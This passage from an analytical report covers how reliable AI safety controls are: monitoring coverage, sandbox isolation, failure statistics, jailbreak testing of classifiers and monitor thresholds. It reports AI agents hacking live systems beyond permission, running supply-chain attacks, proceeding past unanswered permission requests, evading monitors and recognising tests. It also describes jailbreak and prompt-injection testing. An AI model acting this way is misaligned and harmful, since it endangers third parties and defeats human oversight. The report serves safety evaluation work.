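OpenAI had a reason to leave the classifiers off, because a test of hacking ability is of little use if a filter blocks the hacking. Some of a developer's most dangerous work will therefore always lack some of the usual controls, which makes it more important that the others are in place. OpenAI now plans to strengthen basic protection for all its research systems, add safeguards for higher-risk workloads, and read more of the reasoning that models write out as they work. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI also promised to alert staff within 30 minutes, but faster alerts will not help with workloads that are not monitored.

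Anthropic's disclosures mostly describe gaps, the largest being the 133 million contractor exchanges that ran without bioweapon classifiers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates the start of this gap to May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with those safeguards, so the contractor traffic had lacked them from the beginning. An alarm for drops in coverage would have missed the gap, because coverage of that traffic never dropped. To find such a gap, a developer needs to list every way people can reach its models and check each one for the control.

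Anthropic's monitoring of its staff's use of models had gaps too. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that after-the-fact monitoring did not reach all employees or all use on sensitive clusters, the groups of computers where a misbehaving model could do unusual damage. After one incident in which a model bypassed permissions, Anthropic could not confirm part of its account because it had no monitoring record to check. Missing coverage can thus make the incident log less reliable. Anthropic has said it hopes to improve this coverage, but its August extension of monitoring to most other internal use could still leave out the use that matters most, as the 98.5% does.

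### Test environments that were not isolated

A developer can also believe that a control is in place when it is not. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The missing control was network isolation. Anthropic traced the fault to a misconfiguration in another company's test environment, which eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) says was left connected to the internet. Anthropic had deliberately turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, as OpenAI had done in its own evaluation, so the isolation mattered more.

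On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a similar incident with a different cause. Claude Mythos 5, again without its cyber safeguards, took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the Institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so checking the isolation would have revealed nothing new. They would have needed another control suited to a connected model, such as a monitor that blocks actions.

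OpenAI did not fully isolate the agents in the Hugging Face case. They had no direct internet access, but they could reach the internet indirectly through shared internal services. EEI's rule would have required an observer to count that environment as exposed. Isolation failed again in September, during a training run, but a monitor was covering the run and soon flagged the problem.

Anthropic has since added real-time monitoring and hardened its sandboxes. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* also mentions new rules for outside testers and the transfer of 150 product engineers to security work. The rules for outside testers matter here because a developer that counted only the environments it runs itself would have missed the one that failed.

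Anthropic has also changed its tests of the models. Its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe, and its tests now include a hacking exercise with a deliberate misconfiguration and no permitted solution, to see whether a model goes out of bounds. This exercise can show how a model behaves when isolation is missing, but not whether isolation is missing from the next real evaluation.

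These cases show a weakness in the coverage calculation. The invented developer counts a workload as high-risk if the agent has network access and credentials. If staff wrongly believed a test environment was sealed, they would put its workloads in the ordinary class, where a missing monitor hardly affects the figures. The developer could then report 100% coverage of high-risk workloads while an agent with network access ran unmonitored.

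Developers therefore have to measure the access too. Before each run, a script inside the environment can try to reach a harmless server that the developer owns, directly and through any shared services. If it succeeds, the run doesn't start until someone has closed the connection or added the controls that a high-risk workload requires. The same check should apply in environments that other companies operate.

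Suppose the script finds that 50 of the 70 unmonitored workloads in the ordinary class could reach the internet and that their agents held credentials. Overall coverage would stay at 98.5%, but the developer would have had 250 high-risk workloads that week instead of 200, and its coverage of them would have been 48% instead of 60%.

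## Estimating how often a control fails when failures are rare

A control can be in place and still fail when the developer needs it. A catastrophe happens when every barrier fails on the same demand, so the basic relation is:

severe events per year = demands per year × chance that every barrier fails

Suppose that agents at the invented developer attempt to take over outside systems five times a year, or in about one high-risk workload out of 2,000. The four barriers fail at these rates:

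| Barrier | Chance of failure on a takeover attempt |
|---|---|
| Permission limits | 20% |
| Network isolation | 20% |
| Action monitor | 5% |
| Human shutdown | 50% |

If the failures are independent, all four barriers fail on 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.1% of attempts. With five attempts a year, the annual chance of a catastrophe is about 0.5%.

A control's failure rate depends on its coverage. The monitor's 5% failure rate applies only if it reads every high-risk workload. At the 60% coverage from the earlier example, it fails on 43% of attempts, which raises the annual chance of a catastrophe to 4.3%.

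The number of demands is also uncertain, because the developer can count the stopped attempts and potential catastrophes in its register but not the attempts that nobody noticed.

### Failure on demand and the gap between tests

Engineers call the chance that a control does not work when needed its probability of failure on demand. IEC 61508, an international standard for automatic safety systems, uses this probability to define four safety integrity levels (SILs). Green and Bell (2017) give the levels for systems that seldom have to act in *Proof Testing*, a paper for the process industry:

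| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Factor by which the system reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Safety equipment often fails without anyone noticing. A shut-off valve that has rusted open looks normal until it has to close. The chance that a system will not work keeps rising until someone finds and repairs the fault, according to HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator. Staff look for such faults with a periodic check called a proof test.

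If hidden faults arise at a constant rate λ and staff test at intervals of T, a fault arises on average halfway between two tests and stays hidden for T ÷ 2. As long as λ × T is small, this gives:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × T ÷ 2

Green and Bell apply the formula to a system with 1.6 hidden faults per million hours. With a test every year, its average probability of failure is 0.7%, which is SIL 2. With a test every two years, the probability doubles to 1.4% and the same equipment drops to SIL 1. With a test every ten years, it reaches 7%.

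If tests miss some of a component's faults, its average probability of failure rises over time. HSE mentions components that a test would destroy and others that staff cannot test while the plant is running. In another of Green and Bell's examples, staff test a component every year but find only half of its hidden faults. Over ten years, its average probability of failure is 5.5 times what it would be with perfect tests.

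The formula also works for some failures of AI controls. Suppose a software update or a changed setting silently disables the action monitor once every five years on average. This adds about 0.8 percentage points to the monitor's probability of failure if it is tested monthly, and about 9 percentage points if it is tested yearly.

However, the formula describes hardware that breaks at random, whereas a monitor can have a blind spot from the start, such as a kind of attack it never recognises. Testing more often does not help with a blind spot unless the tests include that kind of attack.

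AI developers also lack the records that engineers use to estimate failure rates. Green and Bell describe a plant where 750 devices of the same type had 14 dangerous failures in ten years, or one per 540 years of operation. A developer may run thousands of copies of its monitor, but the copies all share the same flaws, and the developer may replace them all within months.

### What a run without failures can prove

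A control that has passed every test has an observed failure rate of zero, but its true rate is probably higher. The number of tests determines how much higher it could plausibly be. If a control fails each test with probability p, independently of the others, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a perfect run would have only a 5% chance:

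(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last column of the table shows how long the tests would take at the 100 staged attempts a month in the monitor's standard.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Time at 100 tests a month |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1 month |
| 300 | 1% | 3 months |
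| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2.5 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 25 years |

A developer needs a control that fails considerably less often than the limit it wants to demonstrate. A monitor that misses 1% of attempts has only a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row, while one that misses 0.1% has a 74% chance. If the monitor misses one of the 300 attempts, the upper limit on its miss rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

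The same reasoning applies to time. After five years without a catastrophe, the upper limit on the rate is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 a year, or more than one every two years. The true rate may be far lower, but five years without a catastrophe is not enough evidence to show that. Supporting the developer's figure of 0.5% a year in this way would take 600 years without a catastrophe.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble real demands on the control, and that the control stays the same. AI tests can easily violate all three assumptions. If 300 staged attempts consist of ten attacks in 30 wordings each, and the monitor reacts the same way to every wording of an attack, the developer has in effect run ten tests. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 26% instead of 1%. Whether the attempts resemble real ones depends on how well the testers imitate an opponent who adapts.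 Changing the monitor or the agent's model also makes the earlier results weaker evidence, and a strict tester would restart the count.

### Barriers that fail together

Confirming that a single control fails on no more than 0.01% of demands takes a long time, so one alternative is to combine two weaker controls. Two controls that each fail on 1% of demands will both fail on 0.01% of them (1% × 1%), but only if their failures are independent.

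A common-cause failure disables several controls for one shared reason. Engineers write β for the share of a barrier's failures that have such a cause. For two barriers that each fail with probability p, a simple approximation is:

chance that both fail ≈ β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

If two barriers each fail on 1% of demands, and a tenth of those failures come from a shared cause, that cause disables both barriers on 0.1% of demands. The remaining failures coincide by chance on another 0.008%. Both barriers therefore fail together on about 0.11% of demands, eleven times the 0.01% expected if they were independent. Adding a third barrier that the same cause disables would not reduce the 0.1%.

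Shared failures account for most of the risk in a typical industrial calculation. The 61508 Association, a cross-industry group that helps companies apply the standard, worked through a pressure protection system in *SIL Calculations* (2024). The system has two shut-off valves, either of which can stop the flow. Each valve would fail on about 0.9% of demands. If 10% of those failures are shared, both valves fail on about 0.1% of demands, compared with roughly 0.01% if they failed independently. The whole system reduces risk by a factor of 777, which falls to 295 after allowing for tests that miss some faults and for more shared failures among the sensors.

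AI barriers could fail together for many reasons. A monitor and an agent built on the same model may have the same blind spots, and one administrator may be able to change both the permissions and the list of approved addresses. In the Hugging Face case, several of OpenAI's safeguards were missing or incomplete at once, probably partly because OpenAI routinely ran research workloads with fewer safeguards.

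In the invented developer's calculation, human shutdown fails half the time. But if the person on duty hears of an attempt only from the monitor, shutdown fails every time the monitor does, and the annual chance of a catastrophe doubles to 1%. A cause that defeats all four barriers would add 5 percentage points to the annual chance, ten times the original estimate, even if it were present in just one attempt out of 100. A developer should therefore look for such causes before it puts much effort into refining its estimate of each barrier's failure rate.

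### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

Two papers from 1993 examined the limits of testing, when aircraft had begun to rely on software to fly. The usual target for such software was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of 3 ÷ n, demonstrating this takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) found no statistical method that could establish a very low failure rate without an impractical amount of testing. Methods that predict reliability from the rate at which programmers find and fix faults also need too much testing. Separate teams can instead write several versions of a program, so that the versions outvote a faulty one. The estimated failure rate then depends on whether the versions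 fail independently, which nobody can confirm without observing very rare joint failures. In earlier experiments, separately written programs failed on the same inputs more often than expected by chance.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined how much confidence a failure-free record justifies for someone who knew nothing about the system beforehand. Under a standard assumption about such ignorance, a system that has run for t hours without a failure has about an even chance of running for another t hours without one. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore give about even odds of avoiding one for the next five. Greater confidence requires strong evidence from before the test. Good development practice and mathematical proof can supply some of that evidence, but Littlewood and Strigini did not think they could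 fill a gap of several orders of magnitude.

These arguments apply to claims of extremely low failure rates. Testing can support a claimed failure rate of 1% or 0.1%, and AI developers can test faster than aircraft makers because they can run thousands of staged attempts in parallel. For a single barrier, running enough tests is therefore easier than making them realistic. But Butler and Finelli's point about independence is still a problem. To show by testing alone that all four barriers together fail on less than 0.1% of attempts, the developer would have to run at least 3,000 attempts against all four at once.

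### Estimating rare outputs of language models

When failures are rare, nothing goes wrong in most runs of an ordinary test. Since 2024, researchers have developed ways to estimate the probability of a language model's rare outputs from far fewer runs. A developer could use these methods to estimate how often a control faces a demand, such as an agent attempting a takeover, and how often a control fails if it is itself a model.

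*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two approaches. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution changed to make the rare output more common, then corrects for the change. If an input is 1,000 times as common in the changed distribution as in the original, each rare output it produces counts as a thousandth of one. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and calculates how often activity drawn from that distribution would produce the rare output. It can give an estimate even if nobody has found an input that triggers the output.

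Wu and Hilton tested both approaches on very small models, with one, two or four layers, and on eight kinds of artificial text. The rare output was a single token (a word or part of a word) with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about four billion random inputs. They then limited each method to 65,536 runs. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

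However, many of the raw estimates were zero, and Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results with a curve they had fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) objected in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a developer would not have those probabilities. They proposed a score that can handle estimates of zero without such an adjustment.

Parulekar and Liu also tested a new method, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If each of six steps has a one-in-ten chance given the step before, the event has a one-in-a-million chance. On the same kind of small models, this method often did best when the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When the score penalised underestimates heavily, Wu and Hilton's main extrapolation method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A method that tends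 to overestimate may be the better choice for catastrophic risks.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to use a small test to forecast how deployed models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would behave over many more queries. They measured the probability p that each query would produce a harmful answer, rather than recording whether it did. Even a query that a model nearly always refuses has a small chance of producing a harmful answer, and the queries with the highest chances account for much of the risk.

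The method converts each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Among the most dangerous queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it. This makes it possible to forecast the highest p among 100,000 queries from a test of 1,000.

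The method was tested on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly by measuring the probability of one particular harmful answer. For the most dangerous query, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts must have been much further off. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

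A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku was closer to real misuse because it counted any answer that contained a key piece of information. Its average error was only a factor of about 1.5. Jones and colleagues also forecast, with fairly small errors, how often a model would choose power-seeking and similar actions in multiple-choice questions. However, a model may act differently when it isn't limited to a list of options.

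The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test. They assumed that later queries would resemble the test queries and that attackers would not adapt to the model's answers. If attackers do adapt, the most dangerous real query could be far more dangerous than forecast.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probabilities of rarer events in somewhat larger models. They changed the model's weights, instead of its inputs, to make the rare output more frequent, then sampled from the altered model and corrected the estimate for the change. They tested this on more than 300 events, with probabilities down to one in a billion, in GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion weights.

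In Yang and colleagues' simplest tests, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for the rarest events, counting the computation used to adjust the model. On GPT-2 Small, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of runs typically came within a factor of 16 of the true value. Yang and colleagues also tried another recent method, which found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

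*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a sampling method that leaves the model unchanged. The method monitors the model's internal activity while it writes and periodically shifts sampling towards unfinished answers that seem likely to lead to the rare event. In tests on safety-related tasks, it was more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling for both small and large modern models.

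An estimate that is off by a factor of 16 is useful when we would otherwise not know whether a failure has a probability of one in a million or one in a billion, though it would be too inaccurate for most engineering. The larger problem is that these estimates cover much simpler behaviour than a takeover, which would involve a long series of actions in an environment that responds to them. Wu and Hilton studied single tokens, and Yang and colleagues studied text from a fixed prompt. And if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, even an exact estimate from test inputs could be far below the failure rate in real use.

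### The dispute over numbers for AI risk

Researchers disagree about how much such estimates can show when combined. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, thinks developers should model the whole path from a model's abilities to actual harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out this approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which combines detailed scenarios with numerical estimates. SaferAI has demonstrated it with nine models of AI-enabled cyberattacks.

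Supporters of quantitative risk modelling compare AI today with nuclear power before 1975, when safety assessment was largely qualitative. That year, the US nuclear regulator published the first systematic estimate of how likely reactor accidents were. Few such models exist for AI so far. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, models how AI could help attackers write self-spreading programs that destroy data. It notes that little published work connects AI hacking skills with harm.

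The best-known criticism of developers' confidence comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer review five safety frameworks from 2023 to early 2025, some of which developers have since rewritten. They do not speak for MIRI as a whole.

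Their main objection is that developers list the dangers they can foresee, guard against those and treat everything else as negligible. No such list can be complete for a technology that nobody fully understands. Tests can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, and a capable model might deliberately do badly on them, which is a problem that reactor inspectors do not face.

Collman and colleagues still want each developer to estimate its total risk, including the chance that it has missed a dangerous ability or an entire path to catastrophe, "even if that number is itself a guess". They expect honest estimates to be unacceptably high, and suspect this is why developers don't publish any. They agree with SaferAI that developers should quantify risk, but doubt that a list of known scenarios can account for all of it.

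The invented developer's 0.5% estimate covers only the paths in its bowtie diagram. If there is also a 2% annual chance of a catastrophe by a path that nobody has thought of, the total is about 2.5%, and most of the risk lies outside the model. Any figure for such paths would be a guess, but leaving it out amounts to assuming that their risk is zero.

If most of the inputs to a quantitative model of AI risk are expert guesses, multiplying them may be no more informative than asking the experts for the final number. In a chemical plant, by contrast, many of the inputs are failure rates from real equipment, so engineers learn something new by combining them. A written risk model still lets critics challenge each guess separately, and developers can replace some guesses with measurements, such as the monitor's miss rate in staged attempts.

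A developer that published only its estimate of a 0.5% annual chance of catastrophe would greatly overstate how much it knows, because even moderate errors in the inputs have a large effect. If each of the four barriers' failure rates could be twice or half the developer's estimate, the annual chance could be anywhere from 0.03% to 8%. Those extremes require all four errors to be in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a range of about 0.1% to 2% is more reasonable, but it still doesn't account for shared causes of failure, unnoticed attempts or unknown paths.

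Comparisons between options can be more reliable than the estimate of total risk. Extending the monitor from 60% to 100% of high-risk workloads cuts the modelled risk from 4.3% to 0.5%. If agents attempted a takeover twice as often, both figures would roughly double, but the risk would still fall almost ninefold. The proportional reduction is smaller once unknown paths are included, because the monitor may not help with those. With the extra 2% for these paths, the total falls from about 6.3% to 2.5%.

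## Testing controls against people and models that adapt

The rule of 3 ÷ n holds only if tests resemble the real demands on a control. Randomly chosen tests do not resemble the attempts of an attacker who keeps looking for a weak point, and a model may recognise a test of its own behaviour.

### Attackers who keep trying

Suppose testers choose 1,000 attacks at random and a safeguard stops 999 of them. Its measured failure rate is 0.1%, but a real attacker will not give up after one try. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

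1 − (1 − p)^n

| Failure rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 54% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 14% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 10% | 63% |

Attackers may do better than this because they learn from each failure, or worse if the developer bans them after a few tries. Once an attack works, they can repeat it and share it. The safeguard then fails close to 100% of the time against anyone who has the attack, until the developer fixes the safeguard.

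OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accounts for attackers who keep trying by reporting some results by number of attempts. In one test, Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, tried to redirect agents with instructions hidden in outside material. With 15 attempts per scenario, it succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios against Astra and 27.0% against the older GPT-5.6 Sol. With a single attempt, the figure for Astra could be as low as 0.6%. The attacks came from contests held earlier in the year, so attacks written specifically for Astra might succeed more often.

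Attackers also improve when they get better models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network with strong defences and asked models to take control of part of it, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The exercise was easier than a real attack in some ways, since nobody was monitoring the network and a misconfiguration gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But a company that had tested these defences only against GPT-5.6 Sol would have seen no successful attacks.

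The Frontier Model Forum says many developers keep their estimates cautious by giving testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have. For example, they may let testers send more queries than an ordinary user could.

### Five measures of a misuse safeguard

For safeguards against misuse, the most important attack to look for is a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguard on most dangerous questions in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, so one answer is of limited use to a novice, who also can't tell whether it is correct. Five measures describe how well a safeguard holds up:

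| Measure | What it describes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks blocked | Resistance to a fixed set of attacks | Developers may have trained the safeguard on similar attacks |
| Expert hours to find a universal jailbreak | The cost to a determined attacker | The result depends on the testers' skill and tools |
| Capability left after a bypass | How useful the answers still are to the attacker | The next bypass may leave more |
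| Time to repair | How long a known bypass keeps working | The clock may start only when the developer notices |
| False refusals | The cost to honest users | A safeguard that blocks very little also scores well |

A developer can improve some of these figures in ways that make others worse. A classifier that refuses every question about chemistry would block nearly all attacks on that subject, but chemistry students could not use the model for their studies.

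### The results on constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers have some of the most detailed published results. A language model generates training examples for the classifiers from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The classifiers can cut off an answer while the model they guard is writing it.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it for rewards of up to $15,000. The attackers had to get answers to ten dangerous questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team estimated from usage logs that the attackers spent about 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, and nobody got more than six answers with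 a level of detail similar to the unprotected model's.

The attack in one report, which at first looked like a universal jailbreak, relied on a fault in the surrounding software rather than in the classifiers, which is a good reason to test the whole product.

The prototype refused far too many harmless requests for everyday use, so Sharma and colleagues built another version focused on chemical weapons. It refused more than 95% of automated attacks kept out of its training, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computing power. The thousands of hours of human attacks were on the prototype, so their results can't be combined with these figures as evidence about a single system.

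Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four systems against human attackers in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, this time with eight questions. They counted a bypass as high-risk if it got a system to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk bypasses | Queries by testers | Bypasses per million queries | Refusals in ordinary traffic | Computing cost (older system = 100) |
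|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, with separate classifiers for questions and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the question | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Production system, which also uses the model's internal activity | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

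The production system's bypass rate is nearly four times lower than the older system's, but that figure is based on a single bypass. If both systems had the same true rate, the production system would still have had at most one of their 14 combined bypasses about 15% of the time. There is stronger evidence that the newer designs as a group are better than the older system. Together they had eight bypasses in 993,000 queries, a result that would happen by chance less than 5% of the time if they were no better. Even this comparison is rough, because Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and rewards during testing.

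The reduction in wrongful refusals is more certain. The production system's 0.050% rate comes from a month of real traffic. At ten million harmless requests a day, that rate would mean 5,000 wrongful refusals daily. An increase of 0.38 percentage points would have meant 38,000 more each day.

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production system without finding a bypass that answered all eight questions. By the rule of 3 ÷ n, people like them would need at least 580 hours on average to find one. This estimate does not extend to attackers with different skills or tools. In the same kind of test, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the two-classifier system in the third row, but experts outside the reward programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

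Cunningham and colleagues also measured how much capability a model keeps under a bypass. They gave Claude Opus 4 a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, which it normally answered with 74.2% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 32.3% under one bypass of the older safeguards and to 49% under another. Guessing would get about 25%, so the model kept roughly 15% of its advantage over guessing under the first bypass and half under the second. The loss varies so much that a developer can't assume the next bypass will produce poor answers.

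### What expert hours are worth

AISI measures how long its own testers take to find a universal jailbreak. That time rose about 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's announcement of AISI's December 2025 report on trends. AISI still found a way past every system it tested.

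A 40-fold improvement is large, but a few hours of work will not stop a serious attacker with the necessary skill. The figure is hard to compare with Anthropic's because the attackers, the questions and the definition of success were all different. In Anthropic's tests, attackers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of four universal jailbreaks of the older classifiers.

An estimate of how many hours it takes to bypass a control is more useful when combined with an estimate of who might attack. The Frontier Model Forum describes early attempts to do this with expert surveys of how much time and money various attackers would invest. Suppose that 200 people a year would like to misuse a model, of whom 20 could and would spend ten hours on a bypass and two would spend 100. If a bypass takes 100 hours instead of ten, the number of successful attackers falls from 20 to two. The benefit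 disappears if one of the two publishes the method.

Automation further weakens expert hours as a measure. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When software does the searching, the expert hours go into building the tool, and each later attack may need hardly any. Developers then also have to measure how many queries and how much money an attack takes, and how many accounts they would have to block before it succeeds.

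If attackers will eventually find a bypass, the time to repair it matters as much as the time to find it. Suppose someone finds a new universal jailbreak 60 days after each repair. The safeguard is then open about 5% of the time if each repair takes three days, and a third of the time if each takes 30 days. Developers publish few such figures. They would also have to estimate how long attackers had been using a bypass before the company knew about it.

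### Detection rates and false alarms

A monitor for agents usually scores how suspicious each workload looks and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms. A detection rate therefore means little by itself, since a monitor that raised an alarm on every workload would detect 100% of attacks.

The invented developer has 10,400 high-risk workloads a year, and five of them contain a takeover attempt. Its action monitor could perform as follows at three thresholds:

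| Threshold | Attempts detected | Harmless workloads that cause an alarm | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 10 |
| Medium | 95% | 2% | 208 |
| Low | 99% | 20% | 2,079 |

The monitor is the same in every row, so a developer that reports "99% detection" may not have a better monitor than one that reports 80%. Researchers usually compare monitors by fixing the false-alarm rate, for example at 1%, and measuring the share of attacks each one detects. In most of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set the classifiers to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations.

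The false-alarm rate also determines whether staff can act on the alarms. At the medium threshold, the person on duty would deal with about four false alarms a week, and only one alarm in 45 would be real. At the low threshold, there would be 40 false alarms a week, and the person might start to dismiss alarms without checking them. If the developer used the medium threshold for all 10,000 of its weekly workloads, it would have about 200 false alarms a week.

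The developer also has to say whether it is counting false alarms per action or per workload. If the monitor scores every action separately and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of them, a harmless workload with 1,000 actions has a 63% chance of causing at least one. The developer should also fix the threshold before the test. Otherwise it can pick one that happens to catch all the staged attempts, and a real attempt may score below it.

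A detection rate based on unconcealed staged attempts would be too optimistic, so developers make the test harder by instructing a model to avoid detection. When OpenAI did this, GPT-6 Astra could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. This is a reason for concern about the monitors, but it does not show that the model would try to evade them without the instruction.

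### AISI's simulated attacks

In September 2026 AISI published a test of how often models attack when nobody has asked them to. It gave them hard cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the internet, so no real system was at risk. AISI counted the runs in which a model completed a supply-chain attack, meaning that it planted malicious code in software on which other people rely. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives these results:

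| Model | Runs with a completed supply-chain attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | None |

The cyber classifiers, which should block such attacks, were off, so the percentages measure how much the controls would have to block, not how often they fail. To measure failure, AISI would have had to switch the classifiers on and count the attacks that still succeeded.

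The percentages apply only to situations like the simulated one. Suppose that one in 500 of the invented developer's high-risk workloads resembles it, or about 21 a year, and that each attack counts as a takeover attempt. The developer should expect about six attempts a year at 29.2% and slightly more than one at 6.3%. With the same four barriers, switching from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra would raise the annual chance of a catastrophe more than fourfold, even if no control got worse.

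The instructions greatly affected how often Astra attacked. OpenAI's system card reports that AISI recorded 60 attacks in 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access. The 29.2% probably comes from a different set of runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked in only two of 500 runs. Clearer instructions are therefore an easy way to reduce demand on the barriers, but two attacks in 500 runs is still too many for a developer to do without them.

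Astra often sent the simulated user a request for permission and received only an automated reply. In some runs it went ahead even though it had identified the reply as automated in its written reasoning. A request for permission works as a control only if the agent can't continue until a person answers.

The live-internet incident that AISI reported in August gives a rough comparison. AISI found that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs (8%) of a single hacking exercise. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to OpenAI, Sol's cyber classifiers were off and nobody had told the agents explicitly how they could use the internet. These figures can't confirm the 29.2%, because they come from other models and include lesser actions, but they show that agents also do such things outside simulations.

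OpenAI's own tests ranked its models in the opposite order. OpenAI gave them extremely hard hacking problems and placed a decoy server nearby that was not part of the task. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a serious attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI developed this test after the Hugging Face incident and did not train Astra on similar decoys, though it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in general.

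*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Astra improved much less in realistic work settings than in the decoy test. The post takes this as a sign that OpenAI trains away each known failure without removing the tendency behind it. It somewhat overstates the contrast, for example by describing minor misconduct in simulated coding work as almost equally common in both models, when OpenAI reports 30% less for Astra. But the reversal in AISI's test supports the general point, because a low attack rate in one scenario did not predict the rate in another.

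### Models that recognise a test

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied a training method meant to stop models from secretly acting against their instructions. Such actions became much rarer, but the trained models also showed more awareness of being tested. The researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced the misbehaviour, so some of the improvement might not carry over to real use.

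The problem has since grown. Apollo tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra in 2026, and OpenAI's system card reports the results. In 41.1% of samples, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At the highest effort, Astra did so in 50.6% of samples.

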